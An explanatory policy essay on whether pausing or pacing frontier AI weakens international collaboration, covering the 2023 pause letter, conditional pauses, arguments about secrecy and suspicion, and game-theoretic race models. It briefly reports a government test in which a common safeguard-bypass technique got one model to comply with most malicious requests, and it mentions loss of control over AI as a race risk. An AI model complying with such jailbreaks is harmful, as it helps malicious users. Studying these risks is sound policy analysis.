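# Does Slowing AI Development Discourage International Collaboration? Restraint, Protection and Innovation in AI Policy

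## What is being argued, and what "slowing down" and "collaboration" mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed slowing or pausing this work, and some of the companies' chief executives have recently done the same. Some opponents argue that a country that slows its own AI development comes to distrust the countries that carry on, and that its researchers move their work abroad or into secrecy. They also argue that rivals see a call for restraint as an attempt to hold them back.

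Supporters of a slowdown reply that countries that agree to stop together are already cooperating, and that racing destroys trust. This dispute reflects an older one about regulation in general, over whether lawmakers should put protection from harm or room for innovation first.

Some of the disagreement is about what the terms mean. David Manheim, a policy researcher who took part in a 2023 online debate on pausing AI, was surprised by how misleading the terms had been. He thought many opponents were against something other than what supporters had in mind, according to *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post that sorted the positions.

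### The open letter of March 2023

The question reached a wide public through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would jointly write safety protocols for independent auditors to oversee. The letter did not explain how anyone would check that a laboratory had stopped. Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune on March 29 that more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.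 The count later passed 31,000.

In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that only the few developers able to train such large models would have to wait. Products already on the market could stay there, and most AI research could continue. The institute argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by building a system that may prove uncontrollable. It added that stepping back can create trust between scientists and the societies they work in, which is different from trust between governments.

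Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, declined to sign the letter. He wrote in TIME that a six-month pause was better than nothing but that the letter asked for too little. The R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, by three members of a US Chamber of Commerce commission on AI, opposed any freeze. The proposal had little real support even among people worried about AI. The organizers of the 2023 online debate could find nobody to defend a plain six-month pause, and Astral Codex Ten described the letter as a compromise that people had signed to show support for different positions of their own.

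The pause did not happen. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote for the institute in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had if anything sped up. Governments had meanwhile become more active, and 28 countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a promise to cooperate on safe AI. Because this diplomacy took place without a pause, it does not show whether a pause would have helped or harmed it.

### Five ways of slowing down

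A *unilateral pause* is a halt to some AI development by one country or company while its rivals continue. Opponents of pausing usually have this in mind. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing an enforceable agreement with China, and the opponent keeps replying that America must not stop alone. The supporter protests that almost nobody wants that, and quotes PauseAI, the largest activist group in the field, which asks for a treaty that China must also sign.

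Some people, however, have defended a more calculated version of the unilateral pause, which Astral Codex Ten called a "surgical pause". Suppose one laboratory or country is about to build dangerous AI and its nearest rival is two years behind. It could stop for slightly less than two years, spend the time on safety research with the most advanced models available, and still finish ahead. But there may be nobody who knows how long the lead is or when the dangerous moment has come.

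A *coordinated pause*, or mutual moratorium, is a halt that several countries or companies accept together, usually with verification, meaning ways for each party to check whether the others are keeping the agreement. Participants in the 2023 debate mostly agreed on what a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban training models above some size, leave smaller models alone or regulate them more lightly, and track high-performance chips. They would cut off chip exports to governments that stayed outside the agreement and use the ordinary means of treaty enforcement against them. Members would be cooperating with each other while putting pressure on everyone else, so the pause's effect on relations between countries would depend heavily on who joined.

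A *conditional pause* begins only when tests show that a model can do something dangerous. In the general form given in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), if a model has capability X, the developer must delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place. The paper's example is a model that can talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer would have to stop users from extracting the advice and terrorists from stealing the model. Because tests are imprecise, the developer can act when the capability seems near. The commitment is attractive because people can sign it whether they expect the danger next year or never.

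The test results have proved hard to interpret. After two and a half years of such a policy, Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, reported that some of its models had clearly approached a threshold, but it was unsure whether they had crossed it. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models had arrived before the results. Two governments that agreed to halt development at such a threshold would also have to agree on how to judge whether a model had crossed it.

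A pause, conditional or not, may be unilateral or coordinated. Astral Codex Ten quotes David Krueger, a speaker at pause protests, who proposes that company leaders agree to a conditional pause first, followed by the United States and China, and then the rest of the world.

*Pacing* means limiting how fast AI capabilities grow without stopping development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) popularized the term. In it, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that training would continue, but that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it.

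An *outright ban* has no fixed end date. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement, now with more than 134,000 signatures, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely, and strong public support for developing it. A ban can therefore last longer than a pause but cover less, since most AI falls short of superintelligence. It also becomes harder to enforce over time, because as training methods improve and computers get cheaper, inspectors have to watch increasingly ordinary equipment.

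All five are forms of self-restraint, at least for the countries that take part willingly. They differ from technology denial, which means keeping a technology from a rival, for example through export controls on chips, but proposals often contain both. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei backed restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in the same plan that asked American companies to go slower. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto recounts that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, took the plan for an attempt to shut China out of AI governance. When relations worsen after a proposal that combines the two, it is difficult to tell how much of the damage comes from restraint and how much from denial.

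### Four kinds of collaboration

"International collaboration" is just as loose a term. It may mean joint research, where scientists in different countries work on a problem and publish together, or sharing safety information, such as warnings about accidents or the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. It may also mean diplomatic agreements between governments, from declarations to binding treaties, or open trade in technology, the sale of chips, models and services across borders without political limits.

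A government can want more of one kind of collaboration and less of another. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) recommends that the United States seek coordination with China on AI safety and keep its export controls. It also applauds a new hotline on which the two countries can report AI incidents. That program offers more collaboration as measured by talks and warnings, but less as measured by chip sales.

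Restraint can also increase some kinds of collaboration while reducing others. A treaty to stop training the largest models is a diplomatic agreement, even if its members enforce it with export bans that reduce trade. Under the 2023 letter's proposal, competing laboratories would have written safety protocols together, which would probably have led them to share more safety information, but scientists could not have collaborated on the most advanced training runs. A unilateral pause might leave trade in existing products unchanged but push joint research on new models toward countries without a pause. Whether slowing down "discourages collaboration" therefore depends on the kind of slowing and the kind of collaboration.

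### Protection first or innovation first

In disputes over regulation, the precautionary principle is the rule that a lack of full proof of harm is no reason to delay protection. This weak form permits a government to act before scientists are certain, but does not specify how firmly. Strong forms shift the burden of proof to the developer, who must show that a technology is safe before using or selling it.

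Writers switch between the two. Adam Thierer, a critic of the principle and a co-author of the R Street article, begins the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) with a very strong definition, under which innovators must prove that their work will cause no "theoretical harms". He then quotes, as the classic formulation, a sentence from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, that says only that incomplete science should not prevent precautionary measures. The Wingspread participants also went on to place the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. The Future of Life Institute took a strong position in its letter, but only for one class of systems, arguing that developers should build powerful AI "only once we are confident" that its effects will be good and its risks manageable.

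Permissionless innovation is the opposite default: people may try out a new technology without asking anyone, and courts and regulators deal with harms after they appear. The innovation principle is weaker. It requires lawmakers to consider how much innovation a regulation would prevent, but they may still regulate. Thierer uses the two terms for the same idea, which hides the difference between a duty to consider lost innovation and a presumption against regulating.

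Medicines and the early internet illustrate the two defaults. A company with a new drug must give regulators evidence that it is safe and effective before selling it. Someone with an idea for a website in the 1990s just put it online, and legislators and judges dealt with fraud and stolen music later. Each default has a typical failure. Patients die waiting for a good drug that is still under review, and few people notice because nobody can point to the treatment they would have had. On the internet, users suffered harm before there were rules to prevent it.

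Hardly anyone applies a single default to everything. Thierer accepts precaution where harm is highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic, as he says it is with autonomous weapons. Conditional pauses fall in between, since a developer works freely until a test indicates danger and must then justify continuing. People still disagree about whether frontier AI is more like the drug or the website, and whether anyone can tell before the harm occurs.

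### The premise that joins the two disputes

Arguments against pausing and against precaution often assume that a country that restrains itself loses ground to one that does not. The R Street Institute article makes both arguments. It says that a unilateral halt might erode the advantages democracies hold over China, that new rules should come as actual problems arise, and that existing law already covers much of the field. An earlier essay, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, summarizes the worry as "Do you want to lose an arms race?" On this view, if safety advocates slow the United States, people elsewhere will go fast, and those people's competence and values will decide the outcome.

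From there the argument takes two forms. In the dispute over collaboration, the next step is hostility, because the country that has paused sees others catching up and is tempted to coerce them. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, expects research to move underground and to countries with looser rules. In the dispute over regulation, the next step is economic, as companies, investment and skilled people leave for places with less demanding rules.

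Companies reason about each other in the same way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others moved forward, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. For that reason, the company dropped an earlier commitment to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, accept that the problem is real and conclude that a company that believes this should push harder for regulation that binds everyone. The same premise that counts against stopping alone can therefore support stopping together.

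It also has limits. Losing ground takes time, which is why the 2023 letter treated a six-month pause as harmless, and a large lead can survive some delay. A rule about products sold in a country applies to foreign sellers too, so it need not put domestic firms behind in their home market. The premise also assumes that rivals will not slow down whatever one does, which is one of the points the two sides dispute.

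### What different kinds of evidence can show

Manheim concluded from the 2023 debate that the camps differed mostly in their predictions and little in their values. If so, evidence should be able to narrow their differences, though every available kind of evidence has a gap.

Arguments such as Belrose's identify ways a pause could do damage, but they do not show how large or likely that damage would be. Formal models from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, are stricter because they show exactly which assumptions lead two rivals to race and which let them stop. However, they cannot show whether Washington and Beijing fit those assumptions.

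There have been few real pauses and treaties, and people draw different lessons from them. In the 2023 debate, Gerald Monroe took nuclear weapons as proof that pauses fail, since many countries built the bomb, while Manheim took them as proof that agreements help, since more countries would have built it without cooperation. Both arguments depend on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe.

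The diplomatic record on AI is more directly relevant, but as of December 2026 no group of countries has jointly paused frontier AI development. The record therefore includes reactions to proposals and to small voluntary delays, but no evidence of how governments behave during a joint pause. Counts of scientific papers with authors in several countries can reveal changes in joint research quickly and on a large scale. However, they miss private exchanges of safety information, and a fall in the count may have causes other than a slowdown, such as visa rules or export controls.

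Economic studies can come closest to showing cause and effect when they compare firms under a new rule with similar firms outside it. Most such rules concern privacy, medicines or pollution rather than AI, and a study that counts patents or investment leaves out the harm a rule prevented. The text of a law shows what compromise legislators reached, but its effects become visible only after some years of enforcement. Surveys record what people would choose when a question is worded a particular way. A majority of Americans in favor of going slower is some evidence of what American voters would tolerate, but very little evidence of how China would respond.

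## The arguments that restraint drives countries apart, and the replies

Opponents of slowing AI development give at least five reasons why it would make countries cooperate less. They expect research to become secret and the country that stops to lose influence over the rules. They also expect rivals to suspect a trick, poorer countries to feel shut out, and safety advocates to lose the goodwill of developers. Few of these opponents were writing about collaboration. Belrose, for example, wanted to show that a pause would make an AI catastrophe more likely, and listed hostility between countries among the side effects. Readers often have to infer how these effects would reduce collaboration, and some of the arguments are weakest at that step.

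### Research moves underground or abroad

Belrose guessed that a pause would cover the United States and some allies at most, because any country could gain wealth and military power by refusing to sign a treaty, or by signing and cheating. Astral Codex Ten reprinted Belrose's list of likely consequences. Illegal laboratories would appear in the pausing countries and rent training hardware abroad to avoid detection. The researchers who cared least about safety would join foreign companies, and might not have to move because they could work remotely. Governments outside the pause would try to attract AI investment while they had the chance.

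The argument supports a conclusion about collaboration only if people who work illegally cannot publish their methods or warn anyone about an accident. That is very likely true of a hidden laboratory. But researchers who take a lawful job with a foreign company can publish as before, so their departure would change who works with whom more than how much anyone shares. The argument applies to a unilateral pause, and to a coordinated one that leaves out a country with good chips and engineers. It is weaker against pacing, because frontier work stays legal and few people have a reason to hide.

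Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that most advocates are asking for something else. He quotes Yudkowsky's book, in which the aim is to have enough major powers willing to halt that no country falls behind by stopping. The supporter in the Astral Codex Ten dialogue describes a treaty under which the United States and China would monitor each other's data centers, less intrusively than in past nuclear monitoring. An illegal laboratory would then have far fewer places to rent hardware. Belrose objected that an authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide pause might become a permanent tyranny. Alexander called that worry silly, because global treaties usually fail simply because countries do not sign or the terms do not work.

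Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that some secrecy would survive even a treaty with China. Inspectors can find a large data center, but research into better training methods leaves much less to see. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leader stood still, a hidden project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would draw level after slightly more than three halvings, or a little over two years. With a hundredth, it would need between six and seven halvings, or about four and a half years. The estimate ranges from five to fourteen months per halving, so the project with a tenth of the computing power could take anywhere from under a year and a half to nearly four years.

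Progress would probably slow during a pause, since researchers need computing power for their experiments, but it could speed up if AI systems did more of the research. Carlsmith guesses that a treaty on chips could hold for at least a few years. Even before a pause, people could measure how fast training methods improve among researchers with little computing power.

Another problem arises if countries mean to resume development once it is safe. Someone has to judge whether the next model is safe, and the evidence may include the developer's most valuable secrets. Within one country, a regulator can read those secrets and keep them from competitors. An international body would have staff from rival countries, and the United States would assume that anything it showed them would reach China. If either side was also running a hidden project, leaked secrets would speed up that project and shorten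 the pause. Coordinated and conditional pauses both have this problem because both require deciding when to resume. An outright ban avoids it as long as nobody plans to lift the ban. Carlsmith sees AI-assisted checking and truly neutral evaluators as possible partial solutions, but has no full one.

Advocates of slowing down answer that racing causes secrecy too. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by five researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, notes that in May 2026 the US Defense Department agreed with eight technology companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The researchers conclude that leading AI work is moving into places that outsiders cannot inspect. The agreements cover the use of AI rather than research on it, so they are weaker evidence than the researchers suggest. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with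 China, observes that Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models to themselves instead of releasing them openly. Both changes happened without a pause, so a fair test would compare secrecy under a pause with the growing secrecy under a continued race.

Some ways of slowing down do reduce sharing directly. Katja Grace's AI Impacts essay lists about a dozen milder alternatives to a worldwide ban, including publishing less and withholding results that would help other laboratories. A country that chose those methods would be deliberately giving up joint research.

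Belrose predicted that the pausing countries would be tempted to coerce countries that were catching up, and that they would quarrel among themselves over when to end the pause. A treaty that includes the main powers leaves fewer outsiders to threaten, but it does not remove the threat. Carlsmith thinks that even a friendly agreement may have to be backed by the possibility of cyberattacks or airstrikes on data centers, in case a member throws the inspectors out. Countries can only quarrel over when to resume if they coordinated the pause, since a country that stops alone can restart when it likes.

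### The country that stops loses its say

The R Street Institute article makes this argument about security, saying that democracies will need advanced AI to block those who would use it against them. Its historical example is the Soviet Union's secret breach of the treaty on biological weapons. The article also lists international bodies that were already writing AI standards or coordinating policy, such as the International Organization for Standardization. A country that stopped training large models could keep its seat at all of them, although its delegates might have less influence.

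Anthropic makes this argument more fully in its paper. It reasons that the countries that build the most capable AI will shape the rules and norms for using it. It expects that if the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, other countries will want to join it and it will have leverage over Beijing on AI governance, but that if China is only a few months behind, authoritarian governments will help set the norms. Anthropic also thinks safety talks with China have the best prospects when the American lead is large, and that a close race would make companies skip precautions and governments afraid to regulate. As evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, it reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a US government test that used a common technique for getting around safeguards, in which a DeepSeek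 model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

If the company is right, a unilateral pause that outlasts the lead would be harmful, but a shorter one need not be, and pacing could preserve most of the lead. The argument also doesn't rule out a joint pause. According to the Fudan University account, three weeks after publishing the paper Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause frontier development jointly, and insisted that laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions.

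Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts the link between a large lead and safety. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding also points out that Anthropic wants to keep the lead through tighter controls on chips, and that these controls would undermine cooperation. The damage might be greatest if chips prove useful for verification, because a country that cannot buy American chips cannot be monitored through them. This damage would come from denying technology to another country, which a government could do without slowing its own country's AI development at all.

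Ding also expects AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, so a country would lose little influence by pausing for a year or two. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications and logistics. Anthropic, by contrast, expects armies to field new AI capabilities within weeks. Ding concedes that AI may differ from earlier technologies if it begins to improve itself, in which case even a short delay would lose a country more influence. Later evidence can settle how quickly armies and businesses adopt new models.

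The fear of lost influence rests on the belief that China would not slow down. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quoted him while urging the administration to explore pacing AI development with Beijing. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the belief that China would not slow down one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries.

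Grace thinks people worried about AI gave up on restraint too early. They were willing to spend years trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, but thought it hopeless to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. In Grace's view, they pictured coordination as a grand bargain that every country would secretly want to break. Countries often hold back without any bargain. Cloning humans and genetically altering babies could make a country more competitive, but hardly any country pursues either, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. Local rules that develop separately can have the same effect as a treaty if the reasons for them are similar.

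This reply works only if governments come to see frontier AI as dangerous to themselves. A government that expects mainly wealth and military strength from it has little reason to hold back unprompted. Grace answers that people are easier to persuade than experts assume, and that American advocates forget they can talk to people elsewhere. She wrote to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, received replies from about a hundred, and found it much like dealing with Americans. She adds that if the United States would slow down were it not for China, then China could propose that both slow down and expect the United States to agree. Carlsmith similarly argues that if each side announces that the other is bound to cheat, the prediction can be self-fulfilling.

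### Would the followers slow down as well?

Another reply does not require an agreement with China. *America First*, a newsletter essay, argues that the United States might slow the whole field by pausing alone, because if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, a pause would leave them with less to copy. The essay also points out that some of the people who say China copies American models also warn that China would overtake America during a pause.

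Anthropic's paper supports part of the premise. The company says that Chinese laboratories stay close to American ones through talent, American chips that they smuggle in or use in data centers abroad, and distillation, which here means opening thousands of fake accounts with an American AI service, collecting the model's answers and training another model on them. A pause would stop the supply of better answers to copy, but it would do nothing about the chips or the talent. Ding calls Anthropic's assumption that Chinese laboratories depend on large-scale distillation unfounded.

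*America First* admits that its evidence consists of a few social media posts and one researcher's rough estimate. It also says that Chinese teams have invented techniques that American laboratories now use. The essay proposes measuring what share of each new foreign model's abilities comes from American models already open to the public. A high share would considerably weaken the case against a unilateral pause. Even then, followers could catch up with the paused leader and continue more slowly on their own, so a pause would gain time.

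The essay's preferred method would also hinder collaboration. It suggests that American companies could release new abilities more slowly while continuing internal work at nearly the old pace. That might slow the followers and protect the American lead, but it would do so by keeping more research private. A true halt to training would not have this drawback.

China may also be pursuing wide adoption rather than the most capable model. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission on relations with China, said that American companies race for capability, whatever it takes, while Chinese companies race for adoption with free models that are good enough for many uses. Anthropic concedes that a lead in capability is not enough if China wins on adoption. If influence depends on adoption, a country could lose its say over the rules even if it never paused, or keep it during a pause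 by making its existing models cheaper and easier to get. Records of which models businesses and governments in other countries adopt would show how much influence depends on having the most capable models.

### The leader's motives look suspect

When the country leading in AI proposes a halt to development, other countries may suspect that it wants to keep them behind. A freeze would preserve the current ranking, which benefits the leader most, and other countries cannot check whether its stated fear of AI is sincere. If they conclude that the fear is a pretext, they will trust the leader less in other negotiations as well.

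The Fudan researchers apply this reasoning to Anthropic. The company called for a joint pause on June 4, 2026, three days after filing confidentially to go public, and released new models on June 9. The researchers also cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the US National Security Agency to help the agency use a model and design offensive cyber operations. They warn that states may come to use such calls to compete with one another. Americans voiced similar suspicions. The technology adviser David Sacks, who had overseen AI policy at the White House, said that Anthropic was seeking government intervention to protect its position.

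Chinese state media made the accusation more bluntly after Amodei's proposal in September. In the Global Times' *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, the industry analyst Ma Jihua said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no company would really slow down. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call* reported that China Daily, another state newspaper, called the proposal "self-serving" but supported safety talks. State newspapers have their own reasons to doubt American motives, so their articles show what the Chinese government is willing to let people read, not necessarily what officials believe.

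Suspicion of this kind best fits a coordinated pause, because a leader who stops alone lets others catch up. The argument about lost influence fits a unilateral pause and is much weaker when everyone stops. An opponent who uses both against the same proposal is saying that the pause would both sacrifice the American lead and protect it. Carlsmith's worry about leaks complicates this a little. If a joint pause required the leader to share its methods with rivals, it could reduce the lead after all, and the followers would have less reason to suspect a trick.

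Alexander's dialogue contains the claim that China has more reason to pause than the United States because it is losing the race. That makes sense if China expects to fall further behind, but not if it expects to catch up soon. The Global Times article cites a Stanford report that put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, while Anthropic estimated the American lead at several months or more. A Chinese official who believed the Stanford figure would have good reason to refuse a pause.

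Some Chinese readers have taken the American warnings at face value. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) describes how AI Era, an influential account on the Chinese app WeChat, faithfully summarized an earlier essay by Amodei on the risks of AI. AI Era called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although his essay described the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat. One popular account is weak evidence about Chinese policy, but it shows that a warning from an American executive need not provoke hostility.

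Advocates of restraint can add that racing creates suspicion too. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quotes Chinese experts who urged Washington to stop treating AI as a contest with one winner. The American rivalry they objected to also makes a slowdown look like a trick.

The clearest test would be a proposal that requires its author to give something up and comes without export controls. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that by December 2026 Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said their companies had slowed internal development, and that senior Chinese advisers still refused to follow, though they saw room for cooperation on safety. This was only a partial test because Amodei still wanted export controls on chips.

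### Poorer countries see a door closing

Governments with little AI of their own hope to use it for medicine, farming or weather forecasts. The danger for them may be that rich countries restrict the technology before poorer ones have benefited. If that happens, the poorer countries will go on depending on foreign suppliers and may turn to whoever offers better access.

Xi Jinping appealed to this fear at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), Xi called for help for developing countries to prevent "new historical injustice in AI" and opposed stretching national security too far. China offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and promised 30 countries access to an AI early-warning system for dangerous weather. Fortune (2026) reported that 29 countries, including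 Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan, had signed an agreement with China to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

People outside China share Beijing's concern. In Fudan University's *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide*, Carlos Correa, who heads an intergovernmental organization for developing countries, says that AI is above all a development issue for those countries. Lawrence Loh of the National University of Singapore warns of "AI colonialism", in which poorer countries remain permanently dependent on richer ones. Cameroon's minister of posts and telecommunications, whom Fudan University quotes elsewhere, acknowledged that AI brings cross-border security risks but said that its governance must not marginalize developing countries.

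None of these remarks is about a pause in training frontier models. The speakers want access to AI and a part in making the rules, and others have inferred that they would oppose a pause. An analyst quoted by Fortune saw the new organization as China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains. China and its partners founded the organization while frontier development was going at full speed. Its founding is therefore better evidence of what happens when countries feel excluded from a technology than of what happens when the technology's makers slow down.

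Alexander's dialogue contains a partial reply. Under the pause that the pro-pause speaker describes, developers would train new models more slowly, but people could keep using existing ones, so a clinic or a weather service could go on as before. Poorer countries would lose the next generation of models and the cheap copies that tend to follow it. That loss would grow with the length of the pause, so it would be greater under a ban than under a six-month halt.

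The argument is strongest against a treaty that a few powerful countries write and enforce by refusing chips to everybody outside, as most participants in the 2023 debate envisaged. A poor country would have to accept limits it had no part in drafting or lose access to hardware. A unilateral pause would not force that choice on other countries, and pacing or a conditional pause would do so only if the rules reached beyond the companies that adopted them. To test how much of the resistance comes from exclusion, negotiators could offer governments guaranteed access to existing models and a vote on the terms, and see which still refused.

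### Safety advocates lose their allies

The last argument began as a dispute among people rather than countries. In the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), Alexander asked listeners to imagine oil companies and environmental campaigners going to the same parties as members of one "fossil fuel community". He said AI was like that, since two of the largest safety teams worked inside DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies advancing AI fastest. He set out a case for treating the companies with more hostility, but also raised the objection that being friendly with them helped ensure that the companies took safety seriously.

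Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, predicted that a campaign for regulation would fail and that AI researchers would come to see safety advocates as enemies and Luddites. For this to harm international collaboration, the companies would also have to be an important channel for safety information between countries, and they would have to stop sharing it in response to the campaign. Neither Byrnes nor Alexander argues that they would stop. The objection applies to any pause or ban that campaigners try to force on unwilling developers, in one country or many, but it hardly applies to a conditional pause that a company writes for itself or to pacing that its chief executive proposes.

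Grace replied that asking for caution is a way of cooperating with AI researchers, since most of them do not want to destroy the world and many share the worry. In one survey, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 5 to 10 percent. Grace also objected to describing advocates of caution as traitors to a friendship when the other side goes on building dangerous systems. If the concern is that developers might retaliate, Grace argued, people should plainly call that a practical risk. And if safety researchers cannot risk offending the companies, many other people can ask for caution instead.

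Later events have gone against Byrnes's prediction. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. A GitHub user copied the list of signatories on July 28, when it had 1,134 names and anonymous entries (akrolsmir, 2026). Signing was voluntary, so the list does not show what the signatories' colleagues thought, and the 267 who stayed anonymous may have feared trouble at work. Still, a large group inside the companies was asking for what Byrnes had expected to make enemies of them. The statement came more than three years after the 2023 open letter, so public calls for a pause had not turned the whole field against restraint. A better test of the argument would be whether companies in different countries now tell each other more or less about dangerous models, because that is the kind of collaboration the argument says is at risk.

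## What game theory says about racing and stopping together

Opponents of a pause usually assume that a country's rivals would keep developing AI whether or not it paused. Game theory can show when that would be true of governments that act in their own interests. A game consists of a set of players, the choices open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of choices. A combination is an equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

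### Two games and a worked example

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two partners in separate rooms and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Each does better by testifying, whatever the other does, so both testify and serve longer than if both had kept quiet. A promise of silence would not help, because each would still gain by breaking it.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter does best by doing what he expects the other to do, so hunting the stag together and chasing rabbits separately are both equilibria, though both hunters prefer the stag. A promise is useful in this game because neither hunter wants to break it while he believes the other will keep it.

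Suppose two states each choose to race for advanced AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. The winner of a race gets a prize V = 5, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning it. If either state races, a catastrophe happens with probability q and lowers each state's payoff by D = 5. The numbers are illustrative.

| What happens | Payoff to the state | q = 0 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.3 |
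|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | (1 − q)V − qD | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | −qD | 0 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Both race | (1 − q)V/2 − qD | 2.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

With no risk of catastrophe (q = 0), this is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives a state 5 instead of 3 if the other state holds back, and 2.5 instead of 0 if the other state races. Both therefore race and get 2.5 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back. As the risk rises, a state that races alone gets 5 − 10q, which is less than 3 once q passes 0.2. Above that point, each state does better by holding back if the other does too, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because a state that faces a racing rival still does better by racing.

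In this example, the trust needed for a pause depends on q. At q = 0.3, a state should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than about 64 percent likely to do the same. At q = 0.5, the threshold falls to 29 percent.

The switch from one game to the other comes at q = (V − 3)/(V + D), so a worse catastrophe lowers the risk needed for the switch. With D = 45, a 4 percent risk is enough. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through a similar game in which mutual restraint is worth nothing. Even then, restraint can be stable at a 10 percent risk if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The post also describes a "deadlock", in which both sides prefer racing to stopping. In the example, that would happen at q = 0 if mutual restraint were worth 2 instead of 3. Governments that expect mainly wealth from AI may be in that position,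 and then even complete trust would not produce a pause.

### When self-interest favors a moratorium

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the AI race a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. They start from the assumptions that make people want to race, which are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They argue that if both are true, a race would also make great-power war and loss of control over AI more likely, so a state that wants to survive should prefer to cooperate.

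*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND Corporation report, models two countries that simultaneously decide whether to develop AI at a normal pace or to speed up by taking resources away from safety. It concludes that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived risks of speeding up exceed the advantage of being first. Since one country is certain to build the AI in either case in the model, the report is better evidence about pacing than about a pause.

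*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence between two states. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, while a state that pauses has none. If neither state loses control, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Loss of control harms both states by C, which may be far more than 1. If both states make the same choice, the leading state wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Racing against a rival that has paused multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ.

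Comparing the expected payoffs gives two thresholds for each state, with P now standing for that state's own chance of winning. If its rival pauses, it does best to pause when

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P) − 1.

If its rival races, it does best to pause when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)(1 − P) − 1.

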